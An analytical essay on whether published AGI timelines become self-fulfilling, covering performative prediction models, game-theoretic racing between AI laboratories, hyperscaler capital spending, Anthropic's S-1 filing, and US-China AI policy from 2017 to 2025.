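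Merton's bank also has two fixed points, because it fails if depositors expect it to fail and survives if they expect it to survive. Palacio-Vera traces the difference between such cases and the wheat glut to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. In his model, if a significant share of a group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even where a correct private one isn't. The forecaster then mainly needs credibility, rather than knowledge of what would have happened without the forecast.

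AI investors may be trackers, who invest because they expect others to, or hermits, who avoid a crowded market. If they are mostly trackers, we can learn little from a forecaster's accuracy about whether a different forecast would have been just as accurate. The developer in the example would be right whether it announced 2029 or 2035, so it is hard to see how its choice between them could be neutral.

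### Performative prediction in machine learning

Computer scientists face the same problem when they train a model on past data and people then react to its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form. In one example, a bank uses a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. The bank charges applicants it rates as risky more interest, which makes them more likely to default, so the data it collects later partly reflect its own predictions.

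Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have reacted to a model with those settings. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model predicts each case z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have predicted the data it produced any better. Its settings θ_PS minimise the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_PS).
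- A model is performatively optimal if it predicts its own data at least as well as any other model would predict the data that *it* would produce. Its settings θ_PO minimise the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ).

A stable model is a fixed point, since the bank could retrain it on the new data and get the same model back, but it isn't necessarily optimal. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a coin comes up heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, because heads then comes up exactly 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. The average error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the higher forecast makes heads more likely, so the result is easier to predict.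 A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can therefore gain by giving a slightly wrong forecast that makes the world more predictable.

In the date example, chance plays no part and the fixed-point forecast has no error. With more uncertainty, a correct forecast can be almost useless. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) imagines an event whose probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single number is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average. These forecasts give no information about whether the event will happen and have the worst possible squared error. A forecast of 0% would be almost perfect, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

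Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimal models are also harder to identify than stable ones. A researcher can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produced, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every alternative would have produced. For AI timelines, this would mean knowing how the world would have reacted to every date the developer might have announced.

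### When repeated updating settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is how much the data can change when the model changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, so when γ is high, the loss rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the condition ensures that this distance keeps shrinking. The corresponding factor in the original date example is 0.4.

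Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjusted their finances to get a better score, using credit records for 18,357 people. The applicants could change three of the ten features in the data, such as the number of credit lines they had open. When applicants could change these only a little, the model stopped changing within a few rounds of retraining, but when they could change them a lot, it never stabilized. Adjusting the model slightly each round, instead of fully retraining it, also led to a stable model when applicants could change little, although none of the reaction strengths tested met the condition that would have guaranteed this.

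*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence can be very slow when the reaction is only just weak enough for convergence to occur. With a factor of 0.4, about 99% of the initial error is gone after five rounds. With a factor of 0.9, the same improvement takes 44 rounds, which would be too slow to be useful to a developer that revises its timeline once a year.

If the reaction is too strong, a single stable model may not exist, or no known method may be able to find it quickly in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be approximately stable however people react. To get this mixture, a company runs a "no-regret" learning method for long enough and then picks at random among the models it produced. Over time, such a method does about as well on average as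 the best single model would have done on the same data. Picking at random may be practical for software that makes thousands of predictions, but a developer could hardly choose its forecast date for powerful AI that way.

### What the models leave out

The date example assumes that everyone believes the announcement equally and that the degree of belief is known. If only half as many people believe it, each year of undercutting might bring AI forward by 0.2 years instead of 0.4, and the correct forecast would be 2033.5. A developer that had announced 2032.7 would be wrong by about eight months, even if it had judged the technology perfectly. Belief probably also depends on the date itself. People might take 2032 seriously but dismiss 2027 as a publicity stunt, so the earlier date would have less effect.

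The example also has only one speaker, whereas *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies several predictors whose models affect one another's data. The strengths of these influences form a matrix, whose spectral radius measures how much the network amplifies a change over repeated rounds. If the spectral radius is below 1, repeated retraining converges. Above 1, convergence is not guaranteed in general, and the paper constructs cases in which predictors that rely only on their own information keep making serious errors for a long time, whatever method they use.

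Suppose two developers publish timelines, and a one-year change in either one's forecast moves its own arrival date by 0.4 years and the other's by 0.7. If only one of them published, its forecasts would settle down. But if both publish and move their forecasts in the same direction, the effects add up to 1.1, so the changes grow by 10% with each round of updates. This happens even if both developers are only trying to be accurate and ignore the strategic reasons that competing laboratories have to respond to each other.

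Reactions also take time. A 2022 announcement giving 2028 as the expected date would leave investors several years to build data centres, but the same announcement in late 2027 could hardly change anything. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964, using a standard model of farm prices in which supply responds with a delay. Under certain conditions, the price settles after smaller and smaller swings if the public forecast is perfect, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect.

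As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the basic version of performative prediction has no memory, so people react to each model as if it were the first. But a data centre built because of a 2028 forecast still exists after the developer changes its forecast to 2032. Farina and Perdomo's result covers cases where the data depend on all the earlier models, but only for random mixtures of models.

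A bank can learn how applicants react to its model because it makes many loans and sees which borrowers default. Nobody can observe the arrival of powerful AI many times, so any estimate of the real equivalent of the 0.4 has to come from what rivals, investors and governments did after particular announcements.

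## Effects on rival developers and investors

Suppose a developer announces that it expects powerful AI in 2028, two years earlier than the directors of a cloud-computing company had assumed. The directors bring their own estimate forward and order more chips. The developer, or one of its rivals, rents the chips and trains a better model than it could otherwise have afforded. The announcement has then brought powerful AI closer, but any of these steps might not happen.

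### From announcement to capability

To affect rivals or investors, an announcement has to change their expectations, which is harder when several companies are already saying much the same thing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects statements by the heads of three leading developers. Amodei had written that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026", Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Hassabis thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away. An investor who had heard all this would learn little from one more similar prediction. A surprise, such as a cautious company bringing its date forward by several years, is more likely to change expectations.

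People who change their expectations may still not spend more. An investor might expect powerful AI in 2028 but think competition will keep anyone from making much money on it. Other investors don't compare developers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would in effect buy a share of every large AI company. Such an investor might put more into AI as a whole because of the general mood, but no single company's forecast date would make much difference.

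Extra spending doesn't always increase the supply of chips, because factories and power stations take years to build. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. In a shortage, a company that bids more for chips may just take them from another buyer or push up the price.

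According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. If an engineer moves from one leading laboratory to another, the second gains roughly what the first loses. The field as a whole speeds up only if high pay attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else, or if the engineer gets more done in the new job.

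A rival can respond more quickly by releasing a model sooner than it had planned. Customers then get the model earlier, but it is no more capable. Serving them also uses compute that researchers could have used to develop the next model. An early release speeds up progress mainly if it brings in money or puts pressure on other developers.

Compute bought because of a timeline helps fulfil it only if that compute produces new capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the most advanced models, so an investor who pays for a data centre because of a timeline may end up supporting more ordinary uses. Even at a leading laboratory, some experiments fail, and compute is only one source of progress.

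### A game between two laboratories

Rival developers may react to an announcement for a different reason from investors, because each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two laboratories can each keep a steady pace or sprint. In each cell of the table, the first number is what laboratory A gets and the second is what laboratory B gets.

| | B stays steady | B sprints |
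|---|---|---|
| A stays steady | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A sprints | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both stay steady. But a laboratory that stays steady while its rival sprints gets nothing, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks that is. If A puts the chance of B sprinting at p, staying steady is worth 4(1 − p) on average and sprinting is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, which simplifies to 3 − p. Staying steady is better only if

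4 − 4p > 3 − p, or p < 1/3.

Suppose A at first puts the chance that B will sprint at 20%. Staying steady is worth 3.2 and sprinting 2.8, so A stays steady. Then B publishes an ambitious timeline, and A raises its estimate to 40%. Staying steady is now worth 2.4 and sprinting 2.6, so A sprints. When B finds out, it sprints too, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. B may not have intended to sprint when it published the timeline. A's fear that it would was enough to start the race, much as Merton's two nations armed themselves because each expected war.

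The size of the change in A's belief matters less than whether it crosses the threshold. An announcement that raises A's estimate of the chance that B will sprint fivefold, from 5% to 25%, does not change A's choice, because 25% is still below the threshold. An announcement can also lead A to slow down. If A is sprinting because it puts the chance at 40%, and B convincingly promises to take its time, A's estimate may drop to 20% and A will slow down.

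Now suppose a lone sprinter gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first laboratory to build powerful AI would capture most of the market. Sprinting is then better for A whatever B does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. A sprints whether it puts the chance at 20% or 40%, so the announcement doesn't change its decision. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

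An announcement could also change how much the laboratories value winning. If a lone sprinter gets x, where x is less than 4, the threshold is (4 − x)/(6 − x). Raising x from 3 to 3.5 lowers the threshold from a third to a fifth, and the threshold approaches zero as x approaches 4. A developer that publicly describes the rewards of powerful AI as enormous may therefore make a race more likely, even if it says nothing about its own speed.

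Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a prisoner's dilemma like this one as the reasoning of people who favour racing to AGI, then argue against it. They write mainly about states, but much of their argument also applies to companies. They think racing is in no one's interest because the risks are so large, even for the winner, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. They also identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that security therefore depends on who gets it, and that others are racing or soon will be. A timeline supports the first assumption, and a rival's published target may support the fourth. Neither is evidence for the second, which is what makes racing while others hold back look so rewarding.

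Outsiders can't easily tell which game real laboratories are playing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A laboratory would take this position in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also do so in the first game if it thought the chance of its rivals sprinting was more than one in three.

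### Knowing how close a rival is

Timelines often reveal, or seem to reveal, how capable a developer already is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race in which teams can gain an advantage by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

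A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and let μ be 2, so that differences in capability can be worth up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions. The risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, depends on what the teams know:

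- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety and there is no risk.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 33%.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is about 42%.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so most winners are fairly strong and fairly careful. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

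Armstrong and colleagues found that sharing information can instead make the race safer when enmity and μ are both low. If both are halved, to e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows every team's capability. The risk is lower still when no team knows any capability, including its own.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states developing a dangerous military technology and made the chance that the first one wins

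e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. If m is 20, the same lead gives 88%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. Rivals who learn that they are close cut back on safety to get ahead, while rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up. When luck matters more, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning even in a close race, so the reduced competition between distant rivals outweighs the safety cuts between close ones. In the case they plotted, public knowledge became the riskier kind at m = 6, where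 a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

Published timelines could affect m, or at least what rivals believe about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress, or are sure how a technology will work, probably also think small leads are decisive. A confident short timeline encourages rivals to expect rapid progress and to feel sure how the technology will work. It may therefore do more harm than publishing the same information about capabilities while admitting that nobody knows which approach will work.

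Rivals also can't easily check a timeline, unlike the public information in these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The boast was meant to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete, but American officials already feared that they were behind and built missiles quickly. By the time they learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, the United States had 40. A developer that exaggerates its progress to discourage competitors could likewise cause them to speed up.

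Both models measure the risk of disaster, not when the technology will arrive. They include speed only because a team can improve its score by giving up safety. Their results suggest that an announcement could do harm mostly by weakening precautions, even if it hardly changes the arrival date.

### The reasons companies give for spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the biggest builders of data centres for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that they spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October the figure had risen to $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. Even a slight influence from developers' timelines could matter,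 since 1% of the 2026 total is more than $7 billion.

When executives explain this spending to investors, they talk mostly about customers. Amazon's management said in October 2026 that its cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. They said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but that they would miss the opportunity if they did. Fitzgerald counted each company's mentions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and found none from Amazon or Google.

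This is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that AGI timelines directly drive the spending. Shareholders on these calls want to know when they will get their money back, so executives have good reason to emphasise sales even if they privately expect something more dramatic. Executives might also use other words for AGI.

Their commercial reasons depend on forecasts too. Meta told investors that its AI, Muse, was very expensive to run but would become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and would be profitable once its sources of revenue had grown. Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Companies don't make commitments this large on the basis of present sales alone. But the most important forecasts here are each company's own estimates of cost and demand, which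 could be optimistic even if no rival had given a date for AGI.

Fitzgerald's figures also include a $5 billion cut to Microsoft's expected spending for 2026, which the company made because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. An announcement that made Microsoft's directors more optimistic would not have sped up those deliveries.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. A company must file this document, which describes its business and risks, before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Before the filing, according to Karpf, Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the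 US economy.

Investors who accept these claims have a reason to pay for faster progress. If recursive self-improvement decides which company wins, money that brings it closer is worth more than money that only improves the current product. In terms of the two-laboratory game, the company is in effect telling investors, and any rivals who read the filing, that a lone sprinter's payoff is high and a steady laboratory's is close to zero.

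*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that its models were increasingly doing its research, including its safety research. Investors can treat the statement about research as evidence of what AI can already do. It may influence them more than a predicted date would, especially since a company can face legal claims for misleading investors in an S-1.

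Anthropic's expectations lead to new data centres most clearly through its contracts. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the company's planned payments for computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years. These include agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. The lower figure averages $53–66 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The company could hardly have signed these agreements unless it expected to keep growing quickly.

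The suppliers don't have to share Anthropic's views about AGI. A cloud company can build a data centre because a customer has promised to pay for it, just as a chip maker could follow the industry's roadmap while doubting Moore's law. The supplier has to judge whether Anthropic will be able to pay. Anthropic's expectations influence how much compute the industry builds, but Anthropic could have held those expectations and signed the same contracts without ever publishing a timeline.

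### Market reactions

Economists often measure how investors respond to news with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved on a given day without the news, and attribute the rest to the news. Suppose a chip maker's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. If the market rises by 1% on the day of an announcement, the shares should rise by 1.5%. If they rise by 4%, economists attribute the other 2.5 percentage points to the announcement.

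This method works badly when several pieces of news arrive together, as they often do in AI. OpenAI, for example, gave its two dates in the same post as its compute commitments. Its suppliers' shares could have risen that day because investors believed the dates, or because OpenAI planned to buy many chips. A better test would examine a developer that unexpectedly changed its date without announcing orders, financial results or a new model at the same time. Even then, the study would measure only share prices, and a higher share price speeds up AI only if somebody uses it to raise or spend more money.

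Two reactions from October 2026 give a rough idea of what moves investors, though neither comes from an event study. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% on news that its third-quarter revenue had risen by 45% in three months, less than people had hoped. He thinks the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's results disappointed its investors despite the forecast of a trillion dollars in cloud revenue. Recent results seem to have mattered a good deal in both cases, but investors care about them partly because of what they imply about the future.

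### Revenue and demonstrated capability

The main alternative explanation is that investors are responding to what AI already does and how much people pay for it. The Anthropic figures that Huxiu reports fit this explanation well for the most recent period.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% |
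| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% |

Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.6 billion, more than double the first quarter's. Between January and July, the four big technology companies raised their spending plans for the year by around $80 billion. Such fast growth at one of their main customers is enough to explain the increase without any new prediction about AGI. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes the same combination of strong demand and rising costs in the autumn.

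Revenue also exceeded most forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). It had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If spending had followed these public revenue forecasts, it would probably have been lower.

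But revenue can't explain the early investments. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as it earned, and the investors who covered the difference were betting on future models. They may have done so because of the developers' predictions, or because they had tried ChatGPT and GPT-4 and could see how quickly the technology was improving. The second reason is a version of the rival explanation, since it depends on demonstrated capability rather than on anyone's timeline. The two are hard to separate because an impressive product also makes its developer's predictions more believable.

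Expectations may become more important again as companies run out of their own money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. A company that borrows or sells shares to pay for data centres, instead of using its profits, must convince outsiders as well as its own directors. Those outsiders know less about AI and may rely more on public predictions.

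### Slower growth in new computing capacity

Growth in the supply of AI chips slowed as developers' predictions became more specific. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The faster growth followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Anthropic's submission to the White House and OpenAI's two dates both came during the slower period. If developers' timelines were the main force behind investment, we might expect growth to have sped up instead.

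This timing favours the view that investors respond mainly to products they can see, but it doesn't rule out an effect of timelines, because growth might have slowed even more without them. It is also hard for a fast-growing industry to keep multiplying by the same factor. If quarterly additions of chips grow sixfold, from 1 unit to 6, they increase by 5 units. If they then grow 2.5-fold, from 6 to 15, they increase by 9. The growth rate has fallen by more than half, but the industry has needed almost twice as many extra chips, and the electricity to run them.

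Growth in raw computing power also understates how much more AI the industry can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Some of the investment evidently went into making hardware better suited to running agents.

A chip shortage would also produce slow growth, however eager investors were. A new timeline could then do little to increase supply in the following year, but it might have more influence over several years. A chip maker deciding whether to build a factory has to estimate demand long after the factory opens, and current sales are a poor guide to demand that far ahead. A developer's prediction for 2030 could therefore matter more to that decision than to a cloud company's budget for next year.

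## Effects on governments and the US-China race

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would perform many operations in parallel and reason using formal logic. The ministry wanted them to match supercomputers in performance and provide a platform for future work on AI. Other governments took the plan seriously. The United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over a decade on work ranging from chip design to AI software. Britain sent a delegation to Japan in October 1981 to explore collaboration, but set up its own programme, Alvey, in 1984. The European Community's ESPRIT programme, which began in 1983, was also partly a response to worries about Japanese competition.

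The Japanese project advanced some kinds of programming but failed commercially. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, writes that everyone now regards the American initiative as a failure too. Japan's rivals spent heavily partly because they believed an ambitious prediction, but they didn't get the machines that either side had hoped for. A forecast from an AI developer could likewise lead governments to act without bringing powerful AI any closer.

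It is hard to know how much of the American spending was due to Japan. The AI Now Institute notes that the promise of new military capabilities and opportunities for private companies also drove the initiative, so officials might have funded much of the same research anyway. They were also reacting to the Japanese ministry's plan and budget, not just to a forecast. The same difficulties arise with US policy on AI since 2017. Developers have told officials that AGI is close and that China might get there first, but officials had other reasons for much of what they did.

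### From a sales pitch to chip controls

Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way, and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which recounts this episode from a report in The New Yorker, adds that one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

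Officials had a better documented reason to worry about China that year. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan followed other industrial policies that touched on AI, of which *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists Made in China 2025, launched in May 2015, first. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan, so if a published date helped to start the rivalry, it was probably the plan's 2030 target. That target was a kind of public timeline, although it set a goal for national leadership rather than predicting when AI would reach a certain level of capability.

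American companies soon found they could cite Chinese competition in their arguments without mentioning AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors made a similar argument for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

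In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and many of its members came from industry. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and AI's rapid improvement was attracting attention in Washington. But the concern the commission expressed publicly was about China's "plans, resources and progress", and it could have had that concern without any view about when AGI would arrive.

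The commission influenced later policy partly through the people who had served on it. One of its members, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan were among the people behind the controls that the Biden administration announced in October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Chhabra and Buchanan both became technology advisers at the White House.

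Developers' best-known timelines came too late to explain these controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden had approved them by early 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei said in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In a discussion published by The Cipher Brief, Buchanan also stressed that the administration's work on AI began before ChatGPT.

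Older ideas about AGI may still have influenced the controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces the controls to two sources. One was "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting the hardware it needs, which became popular among people working on AI safety. Triolo mentions an influential 2018 report that Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write. The other was a belief that the United States should exploit "choke points", technologies that its rivals need and cannot easily replace. In Triolo's account, people who had worried about misuse of AI in general came to worry mainly about China in 2021 and 2022, partly because they feared it might reach AGI first.

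The officials' own explanations are less clear. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that the CHIPS Act, a law to support American chip factories, was "not an AGI-focused policy at all", but he distinguished it from the export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra justified restrictions on chipmaking equipment by citing the lead the United States and its allies had, and asked how long they could keep it before China developed the technology itself. Someone could reason this way without expecting AGI soon. AI developers and their former colleagues therefore probably contributed to the 2022 controls through ideas and personal connections, but there is little sign that a published forecast of when AGI would arrive did.

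### Short timelines reach the White House

After ChatGPT's release, three ideas spread among US policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Together, these ideas made it seem urgent to stop China from building AGI first. There would be much less reason to hurry if AGI were thirty years away, or if building it second were nearly as good as building it first. After private conversations with senior Biden officials, Axios reported in January 2025 that the officials had planned every move on AI to keep China from winning.

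The best-known statement of this view is "Situational Awareness", a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected superintelligence to follow quickly. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy infrastructure. He also argued that if the country had a comfortable lead, it could give up part of it when it needed time to make its systems safe.

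Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several gaps in this plan. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not start a war to prevent the United States from getting superintelligence first, and that China would later accept American terms or the United States could disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that the US government would value safety enough to slow down, which it might not do if it had just been told that its survival depended on winning.

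Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the essay as reportedly influential in US policy circles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, after people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Aschenbrenner also acted on his own forecast by starting a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he and his investors could profit from the construction he had urged the US to undertake. Transformer reported that the fund managed over $1.5 billion.

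In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI as its top priority. This was five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and the similarity suggests that ideas from the AI industry had reached the commission, though it doesn't show which ideas or how. The commission was likely to warn about Chinese AI anyway, because its job is to look for security risks in the relationship with China. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence of a race "threadbare".

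Governments also may not turn a recommendation into a programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that nobody was yet in a real race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download the weights of many leading models. Countries that believed their survival depended on AGI would be unlikely to allow this.

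A few days before the January 2025 inauguration, Altman told Donald Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). He added that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that the United States would achieve AGI before China.

This is one of the clearest cases of a developer's timeline reaching someone with the power to act on it. It is much less clear that the timeline changed what the companies built, because they had already made their deal. Altman did gain political support. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Trump endorsed the resulting project, Stargate, which its backers said would eventually reach $500 billion. A president's support might help such a project get permits, electricity and investors, but Trump also likes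 to announce large investments and may have been just as happy to announce this one if Altman had never mentioned AGI.

### Winning a race without AGI

The Trump administration asked companies for advice before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In its submission, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027 and argued for strict controls on chip exports to countries such as China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, by Transformer's count, and used competition with China to support every policy it proposed. These included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data.

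The plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster infrastructure projects and more government purchases of AI. This was close to what OpenAI had asked for, but the administration would probably have wanted much of it anyway. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, months before the companies sent in their proposals for the plan.

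The people in charge of the policy also did not all believe in short timelines. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy at the time, thought winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than China's. He therefore preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, since a ban would encourage China to make its own. He saw the race as a competition for market share, which nobody would win at a single moment by building AGI.

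This difference affected export policy. In April 2025 the administration banned exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By late July it had decided to let sales resume (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). In December Trump said he would also approve export licences for the more powerful H200. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

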